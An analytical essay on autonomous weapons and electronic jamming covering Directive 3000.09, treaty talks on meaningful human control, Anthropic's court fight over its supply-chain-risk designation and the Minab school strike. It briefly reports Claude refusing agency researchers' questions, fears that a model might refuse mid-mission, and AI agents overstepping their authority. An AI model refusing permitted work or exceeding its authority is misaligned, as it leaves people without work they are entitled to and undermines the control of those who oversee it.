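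In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations and has had mixed results:

- In August a California court struck down one of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.
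- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in that case defines supply chain risk more broadly and needs no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

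The government also made a reliability argument in the appeals case. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the judges found this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

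Anthropic worries that a system will act when it shouldn't, while the department worries that it will fail to act when it should. A jammer can fail either way, so tests would have to measure both. The appeals court ruled on whether the department's concern was reasonable and left open whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### Do limits slow commanders?

Within tested limits, software can act without waiting for approval, because the commander has already decided what it may do. Hegseth and others who want software to act without approval can still object that limits bring the delay back, but this is true only of encounters that fall outside them.

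The earlier hypothetical, in which waiting for approval led to the loss of ten aircraft in 100 encounters, gives a rough idea of how many would be lost by waiting outside the limits. If the limits covered 95 of the 100 encounters and the same loss rate applied to the other five, waiting would lead to the loss of one aircraft in about 200 encounters. If wartime radar modes put 60 of the 100 outside the limits, six aircraft would be lost. The objection is therefore strongest on the first day of a war, when the threat library is also at its worst.

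A commander can reduce this drawback by writing a second, tighter set of permissions for unfamiliar signals. The software might be allowed to jam an unknown radar, but only with low-power noise and only while the radar is tracking a friendly aircraft. Testers could test these permissions on radar modes excluded from the training data. Some encounters would still fall outside both sets of permissions, and I expect an opponent who learned the limits would look for those encounters.

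The reviews also take time, and Directive 3000.09 sets no deadline for them. But an aircraft in danger doesn't have to wait for them, since they happen months or years earlier. The urgent waiver and the exemptions for defensive systems also remove much of the burden. If the reviews are still too slow, the department could hire more reviewers and testers without changing the standard.

### Loosening the limits quietly

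Other critics object that limits offer little protection if officials can relax them without telling anyone. The targeting doctrine of April 2026, for example, is unpublished, and the latest public version dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Directive 3000.09 is public, but officials could interpret "appropriate", "acceptable" or "substantially" more generously without changing its text. They should document a decision that a weapon falls under an exemption, but the directive doesn't require them to publish that decision or give public notice of a waiver.

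Limits can also drift within a single mission. If a larger box brings seven ships' radars within range instead of three, the chance of at least one false match rises from 1.5 to 3.4 percent, even though the software is the same. Whether the new area differs "substantially" from the one the reviewers approved is a judgment call, and a busy staff may not consider the question.

Defenders of delegation can reply that some secrecy is unavoidable. An enemy who knew that the jammer stops at 0300 would wait until then. That justifies hiding a mission's frequencies and hours, but not the number of waivers granted in a year or the error rate that reviewers accept. The department could publish those figures and give inspectors a log of every change to a system's permissions. Even then, it could rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time, as it did in 2023, whereas only Congress could repeal a limit written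 into a statute.

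## The case for a legal requirement of human control

The main advocates of binding international rules on autonomous weapons are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war; Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has campaigned for such rules since 2013; and roughly 100 states. They want the law to require human control over the use of force, however well the software performs in tests. Part of the appeal of a treaty is that a government that has joined it cannot rewrite it by internal memo and can withdraw only in public.

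### Four arguments for a treaty

Supporters often combine their arguments in a single speech, but each of the four would justify a different rule.

One argument for a legal requirement is that the law already requires judgements that a machine cannot make. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). For example, a weapon that homes on a missile battery's tracking radar receives the same pulses whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a block of flats. A commander could consider the flats before launch, but that judgement is out of date once the battery moves.

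Better sensors could weaken this argument, but not the version that Egypt's representative made in 2023. He said that even an algorithm that can determine what is legal can never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

Another argument is that nobody is responsible for a strike that nobody decided on. Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. If a homing weapon picks the wrong radar and kills a family, the operator launched it without knowing which radar it would find, the commander approved only a type of target, and the programmers did not know where it would be used. A criminal court that requires intent or knowledge may find neither. American targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible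 whatever tools they use, but that leaves open whether it is fair to blame a commander who could not have foreseen the strike.

The ICRC puts more weight on unpredictability and wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'") reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, says the need for rules has become urgent now that AI agents have been shown to overstep their authority. The argument from unpredictability seems the soundest of the four because it doesn't depend on machines being worse than soldiers on average. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. But tests could in principle show that a weapon is predictable enough, so the argument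 supports a ban only on systems that fail them.

The last argument is that machines should not choose which people to kill, even if they choose accurately. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", a statement Stop Killer Robots quoted the following month. No test result could refute this argument. Supporters therefore have to accept that if a machine one day made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the ban would lead to more deaths.

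The UN human rights office is also concerned that, unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them.

The objection to machines choosing people as targets hardly applies to a jammer, which aims at receivers. The argument from unpredictability applies much more directly, because cognitive electronic warfare is meant to produce responses that nobody prepared in advance.

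### What "meaningful human control" means

The campaign's central demand is a treaty guaranteeing *meaningful human control* over weapons. States have never agreed on a definition of the term. The campaign calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component, and the ICRC's concern with foreseeable effects suggests another. Together, these imply that the person who launches a weapon should know what kinds of target it will attack and roughly where and when, and should be able to limit its effects.

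Meaningful control is different from having a human in the loop. An operator who approves a target every 15 seconds, from a screen that shows only a coordinate, is in the loop but has little control. A commander who sends a well-tested weapon against one known radar, in an empty area and for ten minutes, may have considerable control without approving the final attack.

The hypothetical jamming permissions in the previous section would meet this standard fairly well, provided the commander also knows how often the classifier confuses ships' radars with the battery's.

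Diplomats in Geneva have mostly worked with a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They were debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, so a government could argue that very little is appropriate in some contexts, whereas "meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere. Some campaigners have noticed the change, and the UN disarmament office's page for the 2026 talks lists a side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA (2026)).

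### Ban some systems, regulate the rest

The ICRC and the campaign both propose a treaty in two parts. The first would ban some autonomous weapons, and the second would allow the rest but restrict how armed forces develop and use them. The campaign wants to ban systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC similarly wants to ban weapons that target humans directly and weapons that are unpredictable.

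A working paper by the ICRC (2026) would limit the permitted autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A missile battery's radar is military by nature. A civilian airport's radar is not, but it could become a lawful target if, for example, an air force started using it to direct fighters. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could attack the battery's radar, but a human would have to decide whether to attack the airport's. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a receiver may be able to identify a radar's model but not who is using its data.

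The ban on targeting people would not cover a weapon that homes on a radar, because it searches for a machine's signal, even though it might kill the radar's crew. The weapon could still be illegal if its effects were unpredictable.

### Do the definitions cover a jammer?

Three systems from the same imagined encounter show how far current definitions extend. The first only jams. The second finds the radar and sends its location to a missile launcher. The third is a weapon that circles an area, waits for a radar to switch on and flies into it.

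Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, describes autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2024) as systems that "select and apply force to targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". Human Rights Watch (2026) describes them as systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention", which is close to the wording of the American directive.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes such a weapon as a single system, made up of at least one weapon and the technology that works with it, that can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no operator intervenes in those tasks. A system still fits this description even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to damage objects.

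The group kept revising this description, now paragraph 25 of its text, until the end of its final session in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair then explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. On this reading, a weapon isn't choosing among targets in the relevant sense if staff have picked out a specific group of them, such as one formation, but the description still applies if staff have named only a class of targets and the weapon picks from it. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction.

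| Definition | Only jams | Sends a location to a missile launcher | Waits for a radar and attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2024 | Only if jamming is "force" | Yes if the missile launches automatically; no if a person decides to fire | Yes |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Only if the jammer is a "weapon" and jamming "engages" a target | Same, with the sensor, software and missile counted as one system | Yes, even if a person set the type of radar |
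| UN text, September 2026, as the chair read it | Same doubt, but probably yes if it can also burn out electronics | Yes if it *can* fire without approval, even when operators approve each shot | Yes for any radar of one model; no for one battery that staff picked out |

No court or treaty body has tested these readings of the wording. All three definitions clearly cover the weapon that waits for a radar. An ordinary radar-homing missile differs because a pilot usually chooses the radar before firing.

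None of them clearly covers a jammer, and whether jamming legally counts as an "attack" is a separate dispute. The UN draft doesn't exempt systems that cause damage, destruction or injury, but a jammed radar normally works again as soon as the jamming stops. The drones that L3Harris says jammed emitters in the US Army experiment might therefore fall outside a treaty, whether a person or software authorised the transmission. The Hivemind flight in July, in which software only changed a route, is even less likely to be covered.

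The system that sends a location is the hardest to classify. If an officer reads its report and orders the missile launch, none of the definitions covers the system, even though software chose what to show the officer. A treaty with any of these definitions would regulate the last step closely but leave the earlier steps largely unregulated.

### Two votes and a review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of a legal requirement of human control want one on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

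The expert group's chair told a later preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations (2026)). The report lists elements of a possible instrument but does not settle whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states wanted to move to negotiations when the report was adopted, including 70 parties to the convention.

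The matter then went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but the resolution isn't binding. On 29 October its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate an instrument. Excélsior reported 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The full Assembly has voted on earlier resolutions in December, most recently by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

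Support has hardly changed since 2023, when the committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution asking the Secretary-General to report on states' views. The United States was not among the five opponents then. The later resolution goes further by calling for negotiations, so keeping 163 votes is an achievement, though those states did not vote for binding rules.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

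The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

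The opponents give different reasons. In 2023 Russia objected that the General Assembly resolution would undermine the convention's expert group. Three years later, Reuters reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome within the convention, which gives reason to doubt the earlier objection. The United States accepted the September elements, or at least didn't block them. In October it proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding instrument, so it seems to object more to the legal form and the timetable than to having a text. According to CNA's report, Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that one French researcher described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity.

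Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as other states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then agree on much stricter rules, but those rules would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless those countries joined.

### Does existing law suffice?

Both sides accept that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Türkiye made the fullest case for relying on existing law alone in its statement on the September text. It said that references to human judgement and control create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the text as permitting autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, the commander's jamming permissions would be lawful as they stand.

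Existing law prohibits the worst results. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers breaks the law whether or not the weapon is autonomous. But the law doesn't specify how well the commander must understand the software, or for how long and over how large an area the weapon may choose targets. The general rules also applied to mines and blinding lasers, yet states wrote specific protocols on both. Existing law is even less adequate for people who believe machines should never choose human targets, since no current rule forbids it.

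### Could anyone verify a ban?

Human control is harder to inspect than missile numbers, because a single software setting may determine whether a system waits for approval or acts without it. A state could show inspectors an aircraft set to require approval, then change the setting after they leave. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would need most. Anews notes that even after an attack, public information does not always establish how much a human was involved.

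The chair's emphasis on capability would help inspectors a little, because they would not have to prove which setting a crew used. But it would also cover many systems that crews normally operate with approval, and states would be reluctant to declare them all.

Verification is a serious problem for any treaty meant to reassure rivals, but it matters less for one meant to restrain its own members. Much of the law of war has no inspectors, yet it still influences what armies buy, how they train and what soldiers can be prosecuted for. A treaty could also require tamper-resistant logs of who approved what. These wouldn't prevent violations, but they could help investigators prove them afterwards.

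### Human approval and the Minab strike

Critics also point out that people with full authority over their weapons make terrible mistakes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

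The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American target database still listed it as military. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a tool not connected to that database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Planners were using Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and, with Anthropic's Claude built in, helped propose and rank targets.

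Bloomberg, citing unnamed officials, reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab school strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI decided to attack the school. The American commander in the region said that humans kept the final authority. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

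If these accounts are right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike, because people approved the target. The strike would also be evidence that requiring human approval does not prevent such errors by itself. It would weaken the argument from responsibility too, because many people took part in the decision and eight months later the Pentagon had not publicly said who was at fault.

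Supporters can answer that the campaign asks for functional understanding, not just human approval. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Central Command's staff apparently expected Maven to notice stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting such deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An officer who wrongly believes the software has checked a target lacks functional understanding, even with the final say over every strike. To apply that standard to Minab, the treaty would have to cover the software that recommends targets as well as the weapons, and none of the current definitions does.

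## Is jamming different from firing a weapon?

People usually justify giving software more freedom to jam than to shoot by arguing that jamming kills nobody and ends when the transmitter switches off. If the software wrongly jams a ship's radar for 20 seconds, the ship can use the radar again afterwards, but a missile strike can't be undone. American policy has contained an exemption based on this idea since 2012, but its wording is unclear about whether it covers ordinary jamming.

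### The exemption and its missing example

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. The 2012 version exempted autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment), and gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. Non-kinetic means that nothing solid strikes the target. The 2023 version kept the exemption but dropped the example.

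| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Such weapons "may be used" | Such weapons "do not require the senior review" |
| Kind of force | Non-lethal and non-kinetic | Same |
| Example | "some forms of electronic attack" | None |
| Target | Materiel | Same |
| Condition | "In accordance with" the directive on non-lethal weapons | Same |
| Flow chart | None | Asks whether the weapon "only" applies this kind of force |
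| Outside the directive altogether | Unarmed, uncrewed platforms, among others | Unarmed platforms of any kind and anything that isn't a weapon system, among others |

The drafters may have cut the example because they thought it obvious, or because they no longer wanted to commit to it. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which fits the first explanation better.

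The 2012 text gave "some forms" of electronic attack as an example but didn't specify which forms it allowed. It had to exclude missiles that home on radars, which the Department of Defense's electronic warfare policy counts as electronic attack, because they are plainly lethal.

Because of the word "only" in the flow chart, an uncrewed aircraft that carries just a jammer could qualify, but the same aircraft with a warhead added could not.

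### A cross-reference to a directive that excludes jamming

Both versions require the force to be "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). That directive defines non-lethal weapons as those explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage. Their effects should be reversible, so that the target can work as it did before. Reversibility is usually measured by the time and effort recovery takes.

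A jammer seems to meet this description easily, since a jammed radar recovers within seconds and needs no repair. But the directive excludes some electronic warfare capabilities, including jamming, deception, radio-frequency countermeasures and wartime reserve modes. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* summarises this as an exclusion of electronic warfare capabilities in general. The directive's text is slightly narrower, since it excludes "specific" capabilities and does not list microwave weapons that burn out electronics.

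So the exemption depends on a directive that, by its own terms, does not cover jamming. A lawyer could read this in at least three ways. First, the jammer could be exempt because it cannot break rules that don't apply to it. Second, it could need the full senior review because nobody can act "in accordance with" a directive that has nothing to do with the case. Third, the exemption could cover only the forms of electronic attack missing from the list, such as a microwave weapon that stops a vehicle's engine.

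The dates favour the first reading. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, five months before the non-lethal weapons directive that it now cites. The drafters presumably meant the 1996 predecessor, and someone replaced the reference later (the version with the 2013 reference includes administrative changes from May 2017). The mismatch looks like an accidental result of that update. But the officials who rewrote the directive in 2023 had ten years to notice it, and they kept the reference while removing the only phrase that showed its purpose.

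The department's other documents make it hard to argue that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover jammers on the grounds that they aren't weapon systems. Its electronic warfare policy refers to "electronic attack (EA) weapon systems" and has the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set rules of engagement for electronic warfare.

A jammer outside the directive doesn't have to meet any of its requirements. A jammer that is covered but exempt from the two senior reviews must still pass realistic testing and a legal review, and must leave room for human judgment. The exemption is probably the most sensible policy for jamming and probably what the drafters meant, but the text doesn't guarantee it.

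No published decision settles this question. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon told groups affiliated with Stop Killer Robots that it couldn't comment on specific weapons. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could remove the doubt with a one-sentence change, either restoring the example or deleting the cross-reference.

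### When jamming counts as an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined and the United States has signed but not ratified, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Many of its rules for protecting civilians apply only to attacks, so those rules cover jamming only if it is an act of violence.

On the narrow reading, an act is violent only if it can be expected to kill or injure people or physically damage objects. A radar that works again once the jamming stops has not been damaged. Practice supports this reading. The ICRC acknowledged in a 2015 report on the law of war that jamming radio communications or television broadcasts has not traditionally counted as an attack.

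On the broad reading, disabling an object is enough to count as an attack, even if nothing breaks. The ICRC takes this view of cyber operations. A hospital without electricity is in the same trouble whether a bomb or a computer virus stopped the power station. The reasoning extends easily to jamming, because a crew whose radar is jammed for two minutes has lost the use of it for that time.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, mostly takes a middle position. It treats loss of function as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. If the same test applies to radio signals, noise jamming is not an attack, but burning out a receiver with microwaves is.

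Under both readings, jamming is an attack if it will foreseeably kill people, for example if a force jams an airport's landing aid in fog and can expect an airliner to crash. The readings disagree about jamming that causes disruption without hurting anyone.

| Rule in the protocol | If the jamming is not an attack | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Disputed, because one article restricts "operations" and another only "attacks" | Forces may aim only at military objectives |
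| Proportionality | No formal weighing | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precautions | "Constant care" to spare civilians, which applies to all military operations | Also checking the target, choosing less harmful means and cancelling if the facts change |
| Review of new weapons | Applies if the jammer is a "means of warfare", as it very likely is | Applies |

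The broad reading, which counts jamming as an attack, protects civilians less than it appears to. The proportionality rule covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects but, on the usual view, not delayed flights or failed phone calls. A staff officer who accepted that jamming satellite navigation was an attack might therefore find no civilian harm that counts under the rule. Medical services have separate protection that doesn't depend on whether jamming is an attack, so deliberately jamming an ambulance service's radio could be unlawful on either reading.

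The narrow reading seems more workable for a short burst of jamming against a military radar, because a pilot can hardly assess proportionality each time a self-protection jammer switches on. It works badly for jamming that covers a whole region for months, because only the general duty of constant care would restrain the jamming force.

The legal review of weapons does not depend much on this dispute. The United States isn't bound by the protocol's article on new weapons, but the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the autonomous weapons it covers, including those exempt from the senior review. The 2012 version allowed a deputy secretary to waive the senior review in an emergency, but explicitly not the legal review. The 2023 paragraph on waivers omits that exception, although the directive still requires legal reviews elsewhere.

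### Why interference reaches beyond the target

Jamming spreads beyond its target. This is clearest with satellite navigation, because its signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely faint when they arrive. Military receivers also resist jamming better than civilian ones.

Suppose a jammer is just strong enough to defeat the navigation receiver on a military drone 10 kilometres away, and a civilian receiver fails at a hundredth of that power. Jamming weakens with the square of the distance, so the civilian receiver fails out to

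10 km × √100 = 100 km

In this invented example, civilian receivers fail across 100 times the area that the jammer was meant to cover. Terrain and directional antennas would change the figures, but a jammer that can defeat a well-protected target will also defeat poorly protected civilian receivers much farther away.

The curve of the earth shields some bystanders from jamming. A jammer on a 10-metre mast has a line of sight of about 425 kilometres to an airliner at 10,000 metres, but only about 31 kilometres to a ship's antenna 20 metres above the water. In the example, it would affect an airliner 60 kilometres away but not a ship at the same distance. If the jammer flies on a drone at 1,000 metres, its line of sight to the ship extends to about 150 kilometres, and the ship loses its navigation too. Moving jammers onto uncrewed aircraft increases the number of bystanders they can affect.

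GPS interference with airline flights has risen steeply. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that losses of GPS signals in its members' flight data rose by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. False signals are often worse than lost ones, because a crew may not notice them. A false position can trigger the terrain warning system's alarm to pull up while the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated that false signals affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by that August. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month in 2024 because the approach there relied on GPS.

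These figures count disturbed signals, not accidents. Airliners have other means of navigation, and nearly all of the affected flights landed normally. The effects of interference at sea are also hard to prove. When the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in the Gulf of Oman in June 2025, interference was affecting hundreds of ships in the area, but the Emirati energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the tankers.

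Not every jammer endangers airliners. GPS transmits its main civilian signal at about 1.6 gigahertz, while the missile battery's tracking radar in the earlier example used 9.3 gigahertz. A well-filtered jammer that stays in the radar's band does not interfere with satellite navigation, though it may disturb ships' radars. A jammer may affect anything from a single military radar to every phone, ship and airliner within 100 kilometres, so "jamming" is too broad a category for a single rule about human control.

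### Emergency calls and falling drones

The restricted frequency list protects international distress channels, but ambulance crews and the people who call them use ordinary mobile networks. Many of these networks rely on satellite time signals to keep their base stations synchronised. Some drones are also controlled through the mobile network, and a force that jams such a drone's connection may cut off everyone else in the same cell. Even if the network recovers as soon as the jamming stops, a patient may die or suffer lasting harm because an ambulance couldn't be called in time.

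A jammed drone may also fall on someone. If its motors stop at a height of 150 metres while it is flying at 30 metres per second, it takes about 5.5 seconds to reach the ground and can travel up to 165 metres, ignoring air resistance. If it carries explosives, they land at a point that neither side chose. Other drones hover, land or fly home when they lose their link, and the jammer's operator usually cannot know what a particular drone will do. The risk to people below hardly matters over open sea, but over a city it arises whether the drone is jammed or shot down, which makes jamming there very similar to firing a weapon.

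The non-lethal weapons directive states as policy that such weapons reduce the probability of death and damage without eliminating it. "Non-lethal" describes what the designers intended, so a commander still has to consider what is underneath the target.

### Jamming one's own side

Jamming affects friendly receivers partly because they are close to the jammer. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft jams a radar 40 kilometres ahead while a friendly fighter flies 2 kilometres behind it. If the jammer transmitted equally in all directions, the fighter would receive (40/2)², or 400, times as much jamming power as the radar. If the antenna sends only a thousandth as much power backward as forward, the fighter still receives 40 percent as much as the radar. Whether this interferes with the fighter's systems depends on the frequencies they are using.

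The Defense Department's electronic warfare policy requires officials to evaluate mutual interference between American and allied systems. It also makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for assessing how vulnerable American weapons are to accidental friendly interference. These tests work best when engineers know in advance what each system will transmit, so two systems that adapt to each other are harder to test. If a jammer misidentifies an allied radar as an enemy one, the radar may change frequency, as designed. The jammer may then classify the change as typical enemy behaviour and follow the radar to the new frequency. Both systems would be working correctly, but the allied crew would be unable to use its radar until a person noticed the problem.

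Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk to allies on 12 June, a week after the White House ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. He warned that an incident with a hastily fielded autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflight, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one deliberately. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. The letter covers autonomous weapons in general and does not mention jamming. But an adversary could cheaply provoke an incident with a jammer by placing a transmitter that imitates a hostile radar next to the host country's airport. That would lead to a diplomatic complaint, whereas deceiving a missile in the same way could kill people.

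### Escalation

Jamming can start or worsen a crisis because the crew being jammed cannot tell what will follow. An air defence radar may go blind because someone is testing equipment, because a reconnaissance aircraft is protecting itself, or because bombers are on the way. The radar would recover once the jamming stopped, but a crew that expects bombers has good reason not to wait. Jamming early-warning radars or satellites would be much more dangerous, since states rely on them to detect a nuclear attack.

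Jamming can also send an armed aircraft across a border. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied fighters shot some of them down. Belarus claimed that electronic warfare had sent the drones off course, while the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate and requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. The public evidence makes the Belarusian account hard to believe for so many drones, but governments will have to take such claims seriously because jamming does send drones off course.

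Autonomous jamming can also start faster than jamming ordered by officers. A government that wants to show restraint can order its officers to stop, and they can explain what they did. If software started jamming in response to an unfamiliar signal, the government may need hours to find out. This is a reason to prohibit software from starting to jam near a rival's forces in peacetime, even if allowing it would be reasonable once a war has begun.

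### A jammer that blinds a radar

How closely jamming a radar is linked to killing depends on what happens next. If two fighters are leaving the area and an uncrewed aircraft jams the battery's radar until they are out of range, nobody dies and the radar works again within seconds of the jamming ending. The claim that jamming needs less human control is strongest in cases like this, where even a mistake would usually be minor.

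The same transmission can also help missiles reach a town. If a battery normally stops eight of every ten missiles fired at the town, and jamming cuts that to three, five more of every ten will land, even if the radar recovers after two minutes. The non-lethal weapons directive allows for this combined use, since it lists making lethal weapons more effective among the benefits of non-lethal ones.

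People chose to fire those missiles and chose their targets, so the jammer did not make the decision to kill. Additional Protocol I requires precautions from those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and the attack would normally include the jamming that the plan relies on. Human control over the strike can then be enough, even if software decides when to jam. This no longer holds if the missiles launch automatically once the radar is blinded, because software that starts the jamming then also starts the strike.

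### A sensor network that reports a location

A network of receivers that only listens is the least violent equipment in electronic warfare, because it transmits nothing at the enemy. American electronic warfare policy classes such listening as support, although its definition of support includes "targeting". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 gives passive sensors as an example of systems that are not weapons and need no extensive legal review.

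That is reasonable for a receiver that warns a base about drones, but much less so if the receiver's output goes to a missile launcher. Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS paper that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, even though something else causes the explosion. NDTV reports that, under the revised targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", which would leave less time between the receiver's report and the launch.

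In the earlier permissions example, the classifier had a 1.5 percent chance per mission of mistaking at least one ship's radar for the battery's, which would happen in about 15 of 1,000 missions. If the classifier controls a jammer, ships in those missions lose their radars for up to 20 seconds at a time. With the same classifier and error rate controlling a missile, the software fires on the ships.

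A person who approves each launch would catch some of the errors, but only by using information from outside the network, such as a ship's own broadcast of its identity. With that approval step, the system is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If the missile launches on the network's report alone, the combination is an autonomous weapon, and the non-lethal exemption does not apply. The distinction between jamming and firing does not hold for such a network, because the network, though harmless itself, determines whether the missile launches.

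### A loitering weapon that homes on radar

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small uncrewed aircraft with an explosive warhead. It flies to an area, circles until it detects a type of radar stored in its memory, and dives into the radar. The original version does this without an operator's approval. The Pentagon's definition of electronic attack covers both this kind of strike and a two-second burst of jamming noise.

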